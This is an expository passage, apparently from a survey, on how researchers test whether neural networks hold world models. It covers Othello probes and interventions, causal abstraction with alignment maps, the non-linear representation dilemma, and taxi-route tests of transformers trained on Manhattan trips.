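The model must also be **emergent**, meaning that it is not readable from the output either. Formally, there must be no simple h from Y to M with h(f₂(z)) = g(z). This excludes cases like a network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, which will contain the sentiment just before its last step. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.

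**Causal.** The model must matter for the output. Let s be a function that picks out some aspect A of the output, such as the tone of a continued review. The model is causal if there is a function φ₂ from M to A with

φ₂(g(z)) = s(f₂(z))

where this aspect of the output isn't constant. In the 2017 network, fixing the sentiment unit at 0 produced negative continuations and fixing it at 1 produced positive ones. If φ₂(g(z)) gives the entire output f₂(z), the model is *causally complete*. The sentiment unit isn't, because the next character also depends on much else.

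The definition concerns a network's internal workings, so accurate predictions aren't enough to meet it. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that looks up the state of a tic-tac-toe board in a table of all possible move sequences. The program would never make a mistake, but they don't think it's useful to say it has a model of the game. Their definition also covers only a model of the current state, not the ability to simulate the effects of actions.

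### Two models that come with the data

Li and colleagues use two examples to show how easily a model can fail the condition that it be learned. The first is word vectors, such as those that word2vec and GloVe produce, in which one direction may correspond to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital. Much of this geometry is already present in simple counts of which words occur near each other. When the designers of GloVe compared their vectors with linear projections of such counts, they found the two very similar. If a network's input consisted of these counts, a linear model of gender or geography in its activations might not have been learned.

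The projections used only the few hundred directions along which the counts vary most. This matters because a full table of counts has a column for every word in the vocabulary, and with that many columns a linear function could reproduce almost any labels on the words, as Cover's formula would suggest. Li and colleagues are similarly cautious about a 2023 finding that language models hold linear representations of places and dates, and think it would take more work to show that these were learned.

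The second example is a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. Suppose a system's state consists of n numbers that change by a fixed smooth rule, and an observer records only one number at each step. Under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive observations correspond smoothly and one-to-one to the full state.

A point moving around a circle shows how this works. Suppose it advances by the same angle ω at each step, and the observer records only its horizontal position, xₜ = cos θₜ. This leaves out whether the point is in the upper or lower half of the circle. But the next observation is

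xₜ₊₁ = cos θₜ cos ω − sin θₜ sin ω

so the missing vertical position is

sin θₜ = (xₜ cos ω − xₜ₊₁) / sin ω

provided that sin ω isn't zero. This is a weighted sum of two observations. A network trained to predict the next observation might well have the point's full position in its activations, where a linear probe could find it. But a linear probe on two successive inputs would find it too, so the position would not count as learned.

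### Applying the conditions to Othello

The equation for a world model holds to a good approximation in the Othello network when M labels squares relative to the player whose turn it is, since linear probes read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. If M instead labels squares "black" and "white", the equation fails for linear functions but holds for small neural networks. Whether the network passes this test therefore depends on both the proposed model and the class of functions. This is reasonable, because someone who knows whose turn it is can convert one version of the board into the other.

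Which squares are occupied fails the condition that the model be learned, because it is a linear function of the list of moves. The players normally alternate, so among games of the same length, who placed each disc, and therefore its original colour, is also a linear function of the list if each move comes with its position in it. Tracking flips is harder. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can also read which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49 when they scored the predictions against a board with that disc changed back.

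The most direct test would train a linear probe with the labels "mine" and "yours" on the list of moves. The experiments use untrained networks as a stand-in, but the two papers report very different baselines. Linear probes on untrained networks were right for 71% to 73% of squares in the 2022 paper, but for only 34% to 37% in the paper by Nanda and colleagues. The lower figures are worse than always answering "empty", which suggests a poorly fitted probe or a different way of scoring. Nanda and colleagues' probe on the trained network was already right for 90.9% of squares at the earliest layer they examined. The network very probably did learn to track colours, but how much it contributed is less certain than the gap between 35% and 99.6% suggests.

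The condition that the model be emergent is easier to meet. The network outputs a probability for each next move, so a perfect output would reveal only which squares are legal moves. Many boards share the same legal moves. For example, a disc deep in a filled corner could change colour without affecting them. So no simple function of the legal moves alone could recover the whole board.

The interventions support the causal condition. Here A is the set of legal moves and φ₂ is the rule that determines which moves a board allows. When researchers edited the network's activations so that the probe read a different board, the network's predictions changed to match the moves legal on that board, even for boards that can't occur in a legal game. The definition divides a network at one layer, but the interventions edited several. Li and colleagues explain this difference by comparing a transformer's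 activations to scratch paper that many layers read from and write to. If so, a probe may be able to find the board at one layer even though changing it may take edits at several.

In the synthetic games, every legal move is equally likely, so the ideal output depends only on the board and whose turn it is. The network's representation of the board could therefore be causally complete, but the network falls short of this ideal. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's legal moves were all correct. From about move 30, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board. This also happened when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares needed to make each legal move playable.

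Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simple rule about the surrounding squares may be enough to find them. But the network still uses its internal board state, since interventions on it after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, some of which use the board state.

### Many local rules

A 2024 analysis of how the network computes the board, described in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), found a unit in one of the early layers that becomes active after certain moves and changes the stored colours of the discs those moves would flip. When A4 has just been played and both B4 and C4 are occupied, the unit shifts the stored colours of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". It does not respond to the same pattern one row down. It responds regardless of whose discs are on B4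 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result.

The 2024 analysis found similar specialisation in the choice of moves. In Othello, 1,036 lines of discs can make some move legal. In three of the later layers, about three-quarters of these lines were covered by at least one unit that detected lines for a particular move almost perfectly. Other units responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, whatever the moves had been, which is useful because some squares, such as the corners, can't be legal moves in the first few turns. Switching off one of the line-detecting units before the last layer lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average, so the network doesn't depend heavily on any single one. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses many independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also has a single compact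 algorithm.

Under the 2025 definition, a board state computed by many local rules can be a world model, just as one computed by an elegant algorithm can. The definition requires the state to be readable, learned, emergent and causal, but doesn't restrict how the network computes it. The network's use of local rules therefore doesn't show that it lacks a model of Othello.

The network's design also limits how it can compute the board. People follow a game by updating the board after each move, which can take 60 steps in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to update the board this way, and this one has eight. It has to check many squares at once, and any method that does so will look like a collection of local checks. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves may be only a few lines long but carry out a long series of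 local checks when it runs.

But the local rules may make the network less reliable in rare positions. A rule for flipping discs that works the same way everywhere would also work there, whereas rules learned separately for each part of the board may have gaps, especially where training provided few examples. Li and colleagues allow for a mixture of the two, since they regard a network that meets their definition only approximately as having a world model that explains only part of its behaviour.

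### One network, several games

If the network's board is tied to the details of one game, training on two games at once might produce two separate boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this with transformers of the same size as the original. They trained each one on a mixture of two games, using ordinary Othello and three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a captured line.
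- In DelFlank, the starting position is different, a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs, and captured discs leave the board.
- In Iago, the rules are those of Othello, but the names of the squares are scrambled.

All the networks learned their games almost perfectly. Chawla and colleagues then trained separate linear probes for each game in a mixed network and used each probe to edit the network's internal board state while it played the other game. These edits worked nearly as well as those made with the matching probe, so the two games seem to share one representation of the board. The probe directions for Othello and NoMidFlip were almost the same (cosine similarity of about 0.95). For Othello and DelFlank the similarity was only about 0.67, but the edits still transferred.

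The clearest result came from Iago, the scrambled game. Its probe directions were unrelated to those for Othello, with a similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation of the whole set of directions raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the best rotation. The researchers also fitted a rotation to the activations themselves. When they fed the network an Othello game and applied this rotation at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. The network therefore appears to have learned the structure of the board separately from the names of its squares.

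The same list of moves can lead to different boards in Othello and NoMidFlip, which is a problem for a network that uses one board representation for both games. Information about which game is being played becomes clearer in the network's middle layers. The feedforward part of layer 4 marks the squares that differ between the games, and one attention head in layer 5 passes this on. Chawla and colleagues edited these components on games that were still possible under both sets of rules. They then measured the probability on moves legal only in Othello, as a share of the probability on all moves legal in just one of the games. The share was 0.48 without an edit, 0.68 when they pushed toward Othello, and 0.01 when they pushed toward NoMidFlip. Editing a similar attention head had no effect.

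The network trained on Othello and DelFlank behaved differently. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still look like possible Othello games at move 10, and at most one after move 12. In these rare cases, a probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67% accurate at layer 5, while a probe for the Othello board was about 99% accurate. The network had dropped the DelFlank board because keeping it would almost never have improved its predictions. Li and colleagues call models that hold only in some circumstances *local world models*, and they suspect that these are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

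These results strengthen the claim that an Othello network has a world model, because the board it uses is abstract enough to serve several games. They also show that this model can be narrower than the rules allow. The study used only equal mixtures of two games and one size of network, and all its evidence about the board comes from linear probes.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla and colleagues describe a world model as an internal representation that is sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. A list of Othello moves determines the board, so any network that produces different activations for different lists would meet this standard, even with random weights. Their results are informative because of the simple probes and the interventions, which this description leaves out.

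### When the network breaks the rules

A probe for the board tests whether a network has the right state at each move, but not whether it follows the rules that lead from one state to the next. To study whether the original network follows these rules, Cao and colleagues let it generate 1,000 games, drawing each move at random according to its own probabilities and keeping any illegal moves.

Every move was legal in 885 of the 1,000 games. Since a game has up to 58 draws, the 115 games with an illegal move correspond to about one illegal move in 500 draws. This is higher than the 0.01% error rate because that rate counts only the network's top prediction, while random draws sometimes pick a move with a very low probability. The probability of an illegal move rises to 7.1% near the end of the game. The main text describes this as the probability for the next move, but the appendix describes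 the same curve as cumulative over the whole game, so the count of 885 games is easier to interpret.

The late errors fit two earlier findings. Toward the end of the game, the accuracy of Nanda and colleagues' probes dropped, and the network often found its moves before it had finished computing the board state. A network that relied on a single exact procedure would have no obvious reason to get worse at that stage. But no one has yet traced these illegal moves to particular faulty rules.

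Cao and colleagues then asked whether the activations show that a move is illegal. They took positions from real games, replaced the next move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations that followed. A probe trained to distinguish legal from illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94 and an accuracy of 89%. Another, trained to also identify which rule the move broke, was right 78% of the time. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which is odd because a repeated token in the move list is enough to detect them. This suggests that information that is easy to compute from the input isn't always easy to read from the activations of a particular layer.

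Their other detector needs no labelled illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one turn to the next, and whether that distance changes unusually around the move in question. Its AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves in general and 0.76 for moves to empty squares that capture nothing. Using sparse autoencoder features instead raised the overall figure to about 0.75, but that was the best of eight autoencoders they tried. At the threshold they chose for the simpler version, the detector would also have flagged 37% of legal moves in a test set.

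These findings show that, after an illegal move, the network's activations contain information that the move was illegal. A probe or a monitor could use this information, but the findings do not show that the network uses it to choose moves. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim and leave the intervention that would test this to future work. They also cite evidence that the network trained on championship games can treat the same board as two different states when different openings lead to it. The case for a world model is therefore much stronger for the network trained on 20 million random games than for the one trained on championship games.

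## Matching an untrained language model to an algorithm

The Othello edits showed that the network uses its record of the board, which no probe could have shown. But researchers have to find the part of the activations that holds a fact before they can overwrite it, and they usually find it by fitting another function to the activations. Like a strong probe, that function can do part of the computation itself.

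### Swapping parts between two runs

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain it in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The player sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two stars followed by two moons is a yes, and so is a star and a moon followed by a sun and a tree. Two stars followed by a sun and a tree is a no.

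A natural algorithm for this puzzle has two intermediate variables. L records whether the first pair matches and R whether the second pair does, and the answer is yes when L and R are equal. If the input is two stars followed by a sun and a tree, L is true and R is false, so the answer is no. If we then replace L with its value from an input that begins with a star and a moon, L becomes false and the answer changes to yes.

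If some part of a network's activations plays the role of L, making the same replacement there should have the same effect. We run the network on both inputs, copy that part from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer changes to yes. Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*.

Geiger and colleagues build a small network in which the right part is easy to find. Its inputs are four numbers, each 0 or 1, and its first layer has four units:

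max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄), max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The first two units are both 0 when the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1, so together they correspond to L. The last two correspond to R in the same way. The input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives the units 0, 0, 1, 0 and the answer no. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives the units 1, 0, 0, 0. Copying the first two units from the second run into the first changes the first run's units to 1, 0, 1, 0. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the network answers yes, as the algorithm predicts.

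Trained networks seldom represent each variable in its own units. Suppose, writing 1 for true and 0 for false, that one activation is u = L + R and another is v = L − R. Swapping either activation changes both variables. But (u + v)/2 is L and (u − v)/2 is R, so we can recode the activations, swap the entry for L, undo the recoding and let the network continue. An *alignment map* is an invertible recoding of this kind, whose entries the researcher assigns to the algorithm's variables. In earlier work on this puzzle, Geiger and others could not match L and R directly to groups of units in a trained network, but they could after rotating a layer's activations.

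Researchers rarely know the right map in advance, so they train one with a method called *distributed alignment search*. They take many pairs of inputs, work out the algorithm's answer after a swap, make the corresponding swap in the network, and adjust the map until the network gives the same answer. The network's own weights stay fixed. They then test the map on new pairs:

interchange-intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps tested

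This test is appealing because it can distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input. But training adjusts the map using the same kind of evidence that researchers later use to support it.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be any invertible function. They proved that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, under five assumptions:

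- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can reach every output, given suitable activations.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
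- The network already gives the right answer to every ordinary input.

A simplified version of the proof needs only one layer with two activations and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, L. Different inputs have different activations, so we can define a map that recodes the activations for input number k as (k, k). We assign the first entry to L and leave the second unassigned. The first entry can stand for L because k identifies the input, and so determines whether its first pair matches.

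Now we replace the first entry of input 7's list with that of input 12, which gives (12, 7). No ordinary run produces this list, so we can choose which activations it maps to when we undo the recoding. The algorithm's answer depends on the first pair of input 12 and the second pair of input 7. If that answer is yes, we choose activations that make the network answer yes, which exist by the third assumption. Small changes to these activations leave the answer the same, so there are infinitely many to choose from, and every mixed list can have its own. The recoding therefore remains invertible, and every swap gives the algorithm's answer. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer for algorithms with more variables.

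In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm. It identifies both inputs, compares the objects in each pair, and selects activations that lead to the right answer. The later layers only turn those activations into an output.

This argument has the same structure as the argument that BERT holds no more information than the sentence it reads. Tiago Pimentel led that work and supervised this one. Like the argument about probes, the theorem requires that different inputs have different activations. But an unrestricted alignment map also writes the answer back into the network, so the theorem also requires that the later layers can produce every output.

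Both assumptions are plausible for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations at every layer, taking all positions together. They conjectured that the last position alone would be enough, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved it. Some models may have words that no activations can make the top prediction, but earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

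The theorem's last assumption is that the network already gives the right answers. This is easy to overlook because the paper's abstract describes the result as covering any neural network. If we swap an entry of input 7 with itself, the list is still (7, 7), and undoing the recoding restores the original activations. The network then gives its ordinary answer, which must be right for the match to be perfect. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an untrained network, and only experiments could show whether researchers can match one to an algorithm.

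### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues first trained a small network on the puzzle about pairs. Each object was a list of four random numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The first left the activations unchanged and searched for the best units, the second was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network, which can compute complicated functions.

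With a linear map, the algorithm that computes L and R matched the trained network well in the early layers and much less well in the third. This agrees with earlier studies and would normally suggest that the network computes the two variables early and then combines them. With the nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network holds the variables.

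The researchers then matched the same algorithm to networks with random weights. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five attempts, where guessing would score about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher accuracy too.

Every kind of map failed to match one algorithm to the network, with accuracy staying near 50% even on the trained network. This algorithm copies the first object into its intermediate variable and does all the comparing afterwards. The activations seemed to identify the input, since a search through 1,280,000 inputs found no two with the same activations. But in the third layer, the activations of the closest inputs with the same L and R were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest inputs that differed in L or R. The first object was still there in principle, but the differences that identify it had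 become very small. The nonlinear map could fit 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but not the full training set. A perfect map may therefore exist even if researchers can't find it in practice.

The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model completes a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is "Juana". Sutter and colleagues used a simple algorithm that checks whether the giver is the person named first or second and outputs the other name. They tested it on four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights, swapping half of the recoded activations at the middle layer.

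Only the two larger models learn this task. But with a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched untrained models of all four sizes with 100% accuracy. It also matched the two smaller models after training, though less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late in training, these smaller models' activations become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

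An untrained model can reach 100% because the score counts only runs with a swap. In an ordinary run, recoding the activations and undoing the recoding changes nothing, so the model's answers are still worthless. After a swap, the list is usually one that no ordinary run produces, so the map can turn it into activations that lead to the right name. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the model solves the task by a particular method, when it doesn't solve the task.

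The largest model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues measured how complex the map had to be at different stages:

| Alignment map | Match with the 410-million-weight Pythia model during training |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| Nonlinear, 4 layers | Nearly perfect, apart from a dip at step 1,000 |
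| Nonlinear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises along with the model's own performance, and comes close to perfect only at the end |

So training did change something that the most complex map can't detect. As with the code lengths for ELMo, the sign of learning was that a less powerful probe or map was enough after training. The researchers got mostly similar results on other training runs of the same model, but in one run they found no good match even though the model had learned the task. They attribute this to the training of the map, which they lacked the computing power to tune thoroughly. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't follow a given algorithm.

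### Two algorithms and a known answer

None of these networks had a known algorithm, so nobody could check which map led to the right conclusion. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a particular algorithm. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the right answer was yes if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too.

The And-Or-And algorithm checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The And-Or algorithm checks whether the middle pair matches and whether the first or last pair does, then answers yes only if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary inputs. After a swap their answers can differ, because one successful check is enough for And-Or-And but not for And-Or.

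While training each network, the researchers also made swaps in its second layer and rewarded the answers that the chosen algorithm predicts. They then froze the network and tested both algorithms on that layer:

| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Accuracy, linear map | Accuracy, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | about 100% |
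| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the nonlinear map matched both algorithms to both networks. This is the clearest evidence that restricting the map helps. But training had placed each variable in its own group of units, where a linear map would easily find it. The experiment doesn't show that a linear map would identify the right algorithm if a network stored its variables nonlinearly.

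### Restricting the map

The simplest response to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which can't turn arbitrary mixed lists into convenient activations. One argument for this restriction is that a linear map, like a linear probe, stays close to operations that a transformer's components perform. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Linear maps remain common in practice. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses *distributed alignment search* to mean a search with a linear map.

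Sutter and colleagues find the linear restriction attractive but can't justify it in general. It assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and they cite evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly. Results from linear maps can't establish the hypothesis either, because a researcher who searches only for linear variables will find only those. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, a researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity, and the debate about probes never settled how to do that.

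Even linear maps can mislead. In an example of grammatical agreement, *Parasite Features* (2026) adds to a model a neuron that plays no causal role, and shows how an alignment map can exploit it by combining it with the direction that controls grammatical number. An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a layer has two activations, c and d, and the network answers yes when c is positive. No later layer reads d, which merely records some fact about the input as −2 or 2. The map rotates the activations by 45 degrees, so that one of its entries is (c + d)/√2. Swapping this entry between runs changes c to

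c + ½ [(c′ − c) + (d′ − d)]

where c′ and d′ come from the other run. If c is −1 in both runs, and d is −2 in the first and 2 in the second, the new value of c is −1 + ½ × 4 = 1. The answer changes from no to yes, and it appears to depend on the fact that d records. The network itself never used d. The swap copied the difference in d into c.

Researchers disagree about how serious such cases are. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2024 paper that called them "interpretability illusions" and a reply that attributed them to particular ways of evaluating the swaps.

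A restriction can also limit how much the map stretches vectors. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that can't increase the length of any vector, both when reading the activations and when writing them back. This prevents the maps from magnifying tiny differences between activations, which would rule out some of the faint signals that ordinary linear probes read from untrained vision networks. The paper still allows for more than one alignment between the same network and algorithm.

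### Requiring the match to hold for new inputs

The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work on other inputs. The map in the proof is in effect an enormous table of input numbers, which is extreme overfitting. A researcher could therefore require a map to work on inputs unlike those it learned from.

Sutter and colleagues tried this with the sentences about Juana and Kristi. In the main experiment, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested on entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-weight model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

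This result weakens the most striking finding, since the 100% match with an untrained model apparently depended on names in the map's training data. As with the random tags for ELMo, testing on unseen sentences was not enough because the map could still rely on words it was trained on, so the researcher has to know which shortcut to exclude.

Geiger and colleagues argue that generalisation matters because people usually want an explanation in order to predict what a system will do next. Suppose a child solves the puzzle when the first pair is shapes and the second is faces. If she computes L and R and compares them, she should also solve it when the second pair is arrows, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, the intermediate state that recorded "same expression" didn't represent sameness in general. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which causal variables found with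 linear maps helped predict how language models behave on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps, even with reversible neural networks of many layers. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map worked in most of the other experiments. The difficulty of learning the maps therefore does not, by itself, fully protect against false matches.

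This problem affects the Othello edits less than it affects a trained alignment map. Researchers trained the Othello probes to read the board, not to make the edited network produce legal moves, so the moves the network predicted after an edit were a separate test.

### Simplicity and explanation

Decades ago, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of the same difficulty, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement and an unrestricted map still satisfies it.

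They accept the result. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some alignment map makes the swaps work, but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Their example is a circuit that computes L and separately computes the puzzle's answer directly from all four objects. It never computes R, and its answer doesn't depend on the L it has stored.

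The stored L and the answer together still determine R, because R equals L when the answer is yes and differs when it is no. The circuit therefore holds the same information as the pair (L, R), much as the difference code holds the same information as the plain code. Under a suitable map, it implements the algorithm that computes L and R and compares them. But setting L to false means replacing part of the circuit so that it computes its answer from the second pair alone. Few people would say that the circuit succeeds because it compares L with R.

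Geiger and colleagues prefer explanations that use simple, general algorithms, partly because systems that learn to generalise may tend to use such algorithms. Simplicity also matters to their account of representation. On that account, a representation must carry information that the system uses, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. Suppose a network handles the puzzle correctly except for one pair of different objects that it treats as the same. An algorithm with that exception built in fits the network better than a simpler one without it, but on the algorithm with the exception, the network makes no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well.

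Preferring simple algorithms doesn't rule out the matches in the theorem, because the algorithm that compares L with R is very simple and all the complexity is in the map. The preference would have to cover the map as well, and any measure of a map's complexity depends on the researcher's choices, as description length does for probes. Sutter and colleagues' results for Pythia suggest that complexity is the right thing to examine, since the maps needed became simpler as the model learned its task. They have no principled rule for how simple a map must be before the match counts.

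## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: testing for a world model through behaviour and retraining

The results of probes and alignment maps depend on the class of functions a researcher chooses for reading the activations. A test that uses only a network's outputs avoids this problem. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test for data from a *deterministic finite automaton*, a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Board games fit this description, as does driving through a city, where the state is the corner the car has reached and each turn leads to exactly one other corner.

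### A town with six corners

Suppose a town has three street corners in a row, A, B and C from west to east, and three more directly south of them, D, E and F. Every street is one-way and leads east or south, and every ride starts at A.

| Route from A | Corner reached | All continuations the streets allow |
|---|---|---|
| south | D | "east"; "east, east" |
| south, east | E | "east" |
| east, south | E | "east" |
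| east | B | "east"; "south"; "east, south"; "south, east" |

The routes "south, east" and "east, south" both end at E, so the same continuations are legal after each. A route to D and a route to E do not share all their legal continuations, because "east, east" is legal from D but leaves the map from E. In the 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general result that, in the smallest automaton that describes a set of legal sequences, any two different states have at least one continuation that is legal from only one of them.

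Corners D and E also show the problem with checking only the next step, which is how researchers had usually tested such networks. East is the only legal turn at both corners, so a network that confused them would still get the next turn right and would go wrong one turn later.

In other systems the difference can take much longer to appear. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. With 1,000 rows, a program that ignores the position and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They prove that a network whose next-step predictions are exactly right in every state has recovered the automaton. But the Connect-4 program shows that a network can be almost always right about the next step and have no information about the state.

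### The compression and distinction tests

A trained network gives every possible next step at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a step as accepted if its probability is above 1%. They count a longer continuation as accepted if every step in it passes this threshold.

The *compression* test uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state. The network generates 30 continuations after one route, and the pair passes only if the network also accepts all of them after the other. The score is the share of pairs that pass, and sampling more continuations could only lower it.

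In the *distinction* test, they take two routes to different states. They call the shortest continuations that are legal only after the first route the *boundary*. For routes to D and E, it contains just "east, east". The network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations it accepts only after the first route. The test has two scores:

recall = true boundary continuations that the network accepts only after the first route / all true boundary continuations

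precision = the network's boundary continuations that really are legal only after the first route / all of the network's boundary continuations

A network needs to do well on both the compression test and the distinction test. The random Connect-4 program treats all sequences alike, so it always passes the first, but its distinction recall is 0.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues started from New York taxi records for 2014 and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each ride into a sequence of the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast", and trained a network on these sequences without giving it the map.

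They made three training sets. One has 2.9 million shortest paths between pick-up and drop-off points. Another has 31 million paths that are shortest after adding random delays, like traffic, to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks through the city. They trained transformers from scratch on each set, with 89 million weights for the first and 1.5 billion for the others.

On new pairs of origin and destination, the networks produced legal routes 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path in 97% of cases. The researchers also trained a linear probe to read the current intersection from the last layer.

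| Training data | Next turn legal | Probe reads location | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The origin and the directions determine the car's location, so the information was in the input all along. A linear probe on a wide layer can sometimes read such facts from an untrained network, but here it reached only 10%, so training did make the location readable by a linear probe. The network with the most accurate location probe still treated half of the pairs of routes to the same state as if they led to different states, although all three networks would seem to have learned the map by the two older measures.

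These results are compatible, partly because the tests cover different lengths of route. A probe that is right at 99% of single points could still be wrong somewhere on 40% of 50-turn routes, if its errors were independent. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two routes to the same state, the network trained on random walks passed every time, but its score fell to 50% when they compared complete continuations. A map also includes which streets leave each corner and where they lead, which a location probe doesn't measure.

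### Drawing the map and blocking the streets

To visualise the networks' errors, Vafa and colleagues drew a map for each network from 6,400 routes it generated. They put the intersections in their true positions and drew a real street wherever a route followed one. When a route took an impossible turn, they added a false street, choosing the one that let the rest of the route follow real streets for as long as possible.

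The map for random walks contains streets labelled "northwest" that run east, and others that would have to pass over the streets between their ends. The drawing procedure limits the number and length of streets, and under those limits it could not draw about 2,000 of the 6,400 routes. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just random. But the procedure has to explain every impossible turn by a street, so the false streets on the map don't show that the network stores them.

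The researchers also simulated detours. While the network was generating a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still legal:

| Training data | No turns replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
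| Shortest paths with traffic | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

Sequences in the shortest-path data have about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns puts a detour in about a third of rides. About a third of the rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail, whereas a driver with a map would find another way.

But the networks trained on shortest paths had seen only efficient routes, so detours were unfamiliar to them. The compression test also used unfamiliar routes, because the researchers generated them by walking at random backwards from the shared corner. A network can give a legal turn less than 1% probability because the turn is inefficient, even if it has learned that the street exists. So for these two networks the tests measure a mixture of failure to learn the map, unfamiliar routes and a learned preference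 for short ones.

The network trained on random walks doesn't have this excuse, but its scores depend heavily on the threshold for accepting a turn:

| Probability a turn needs | Compression, random walks | Distinction recall, random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.11 |

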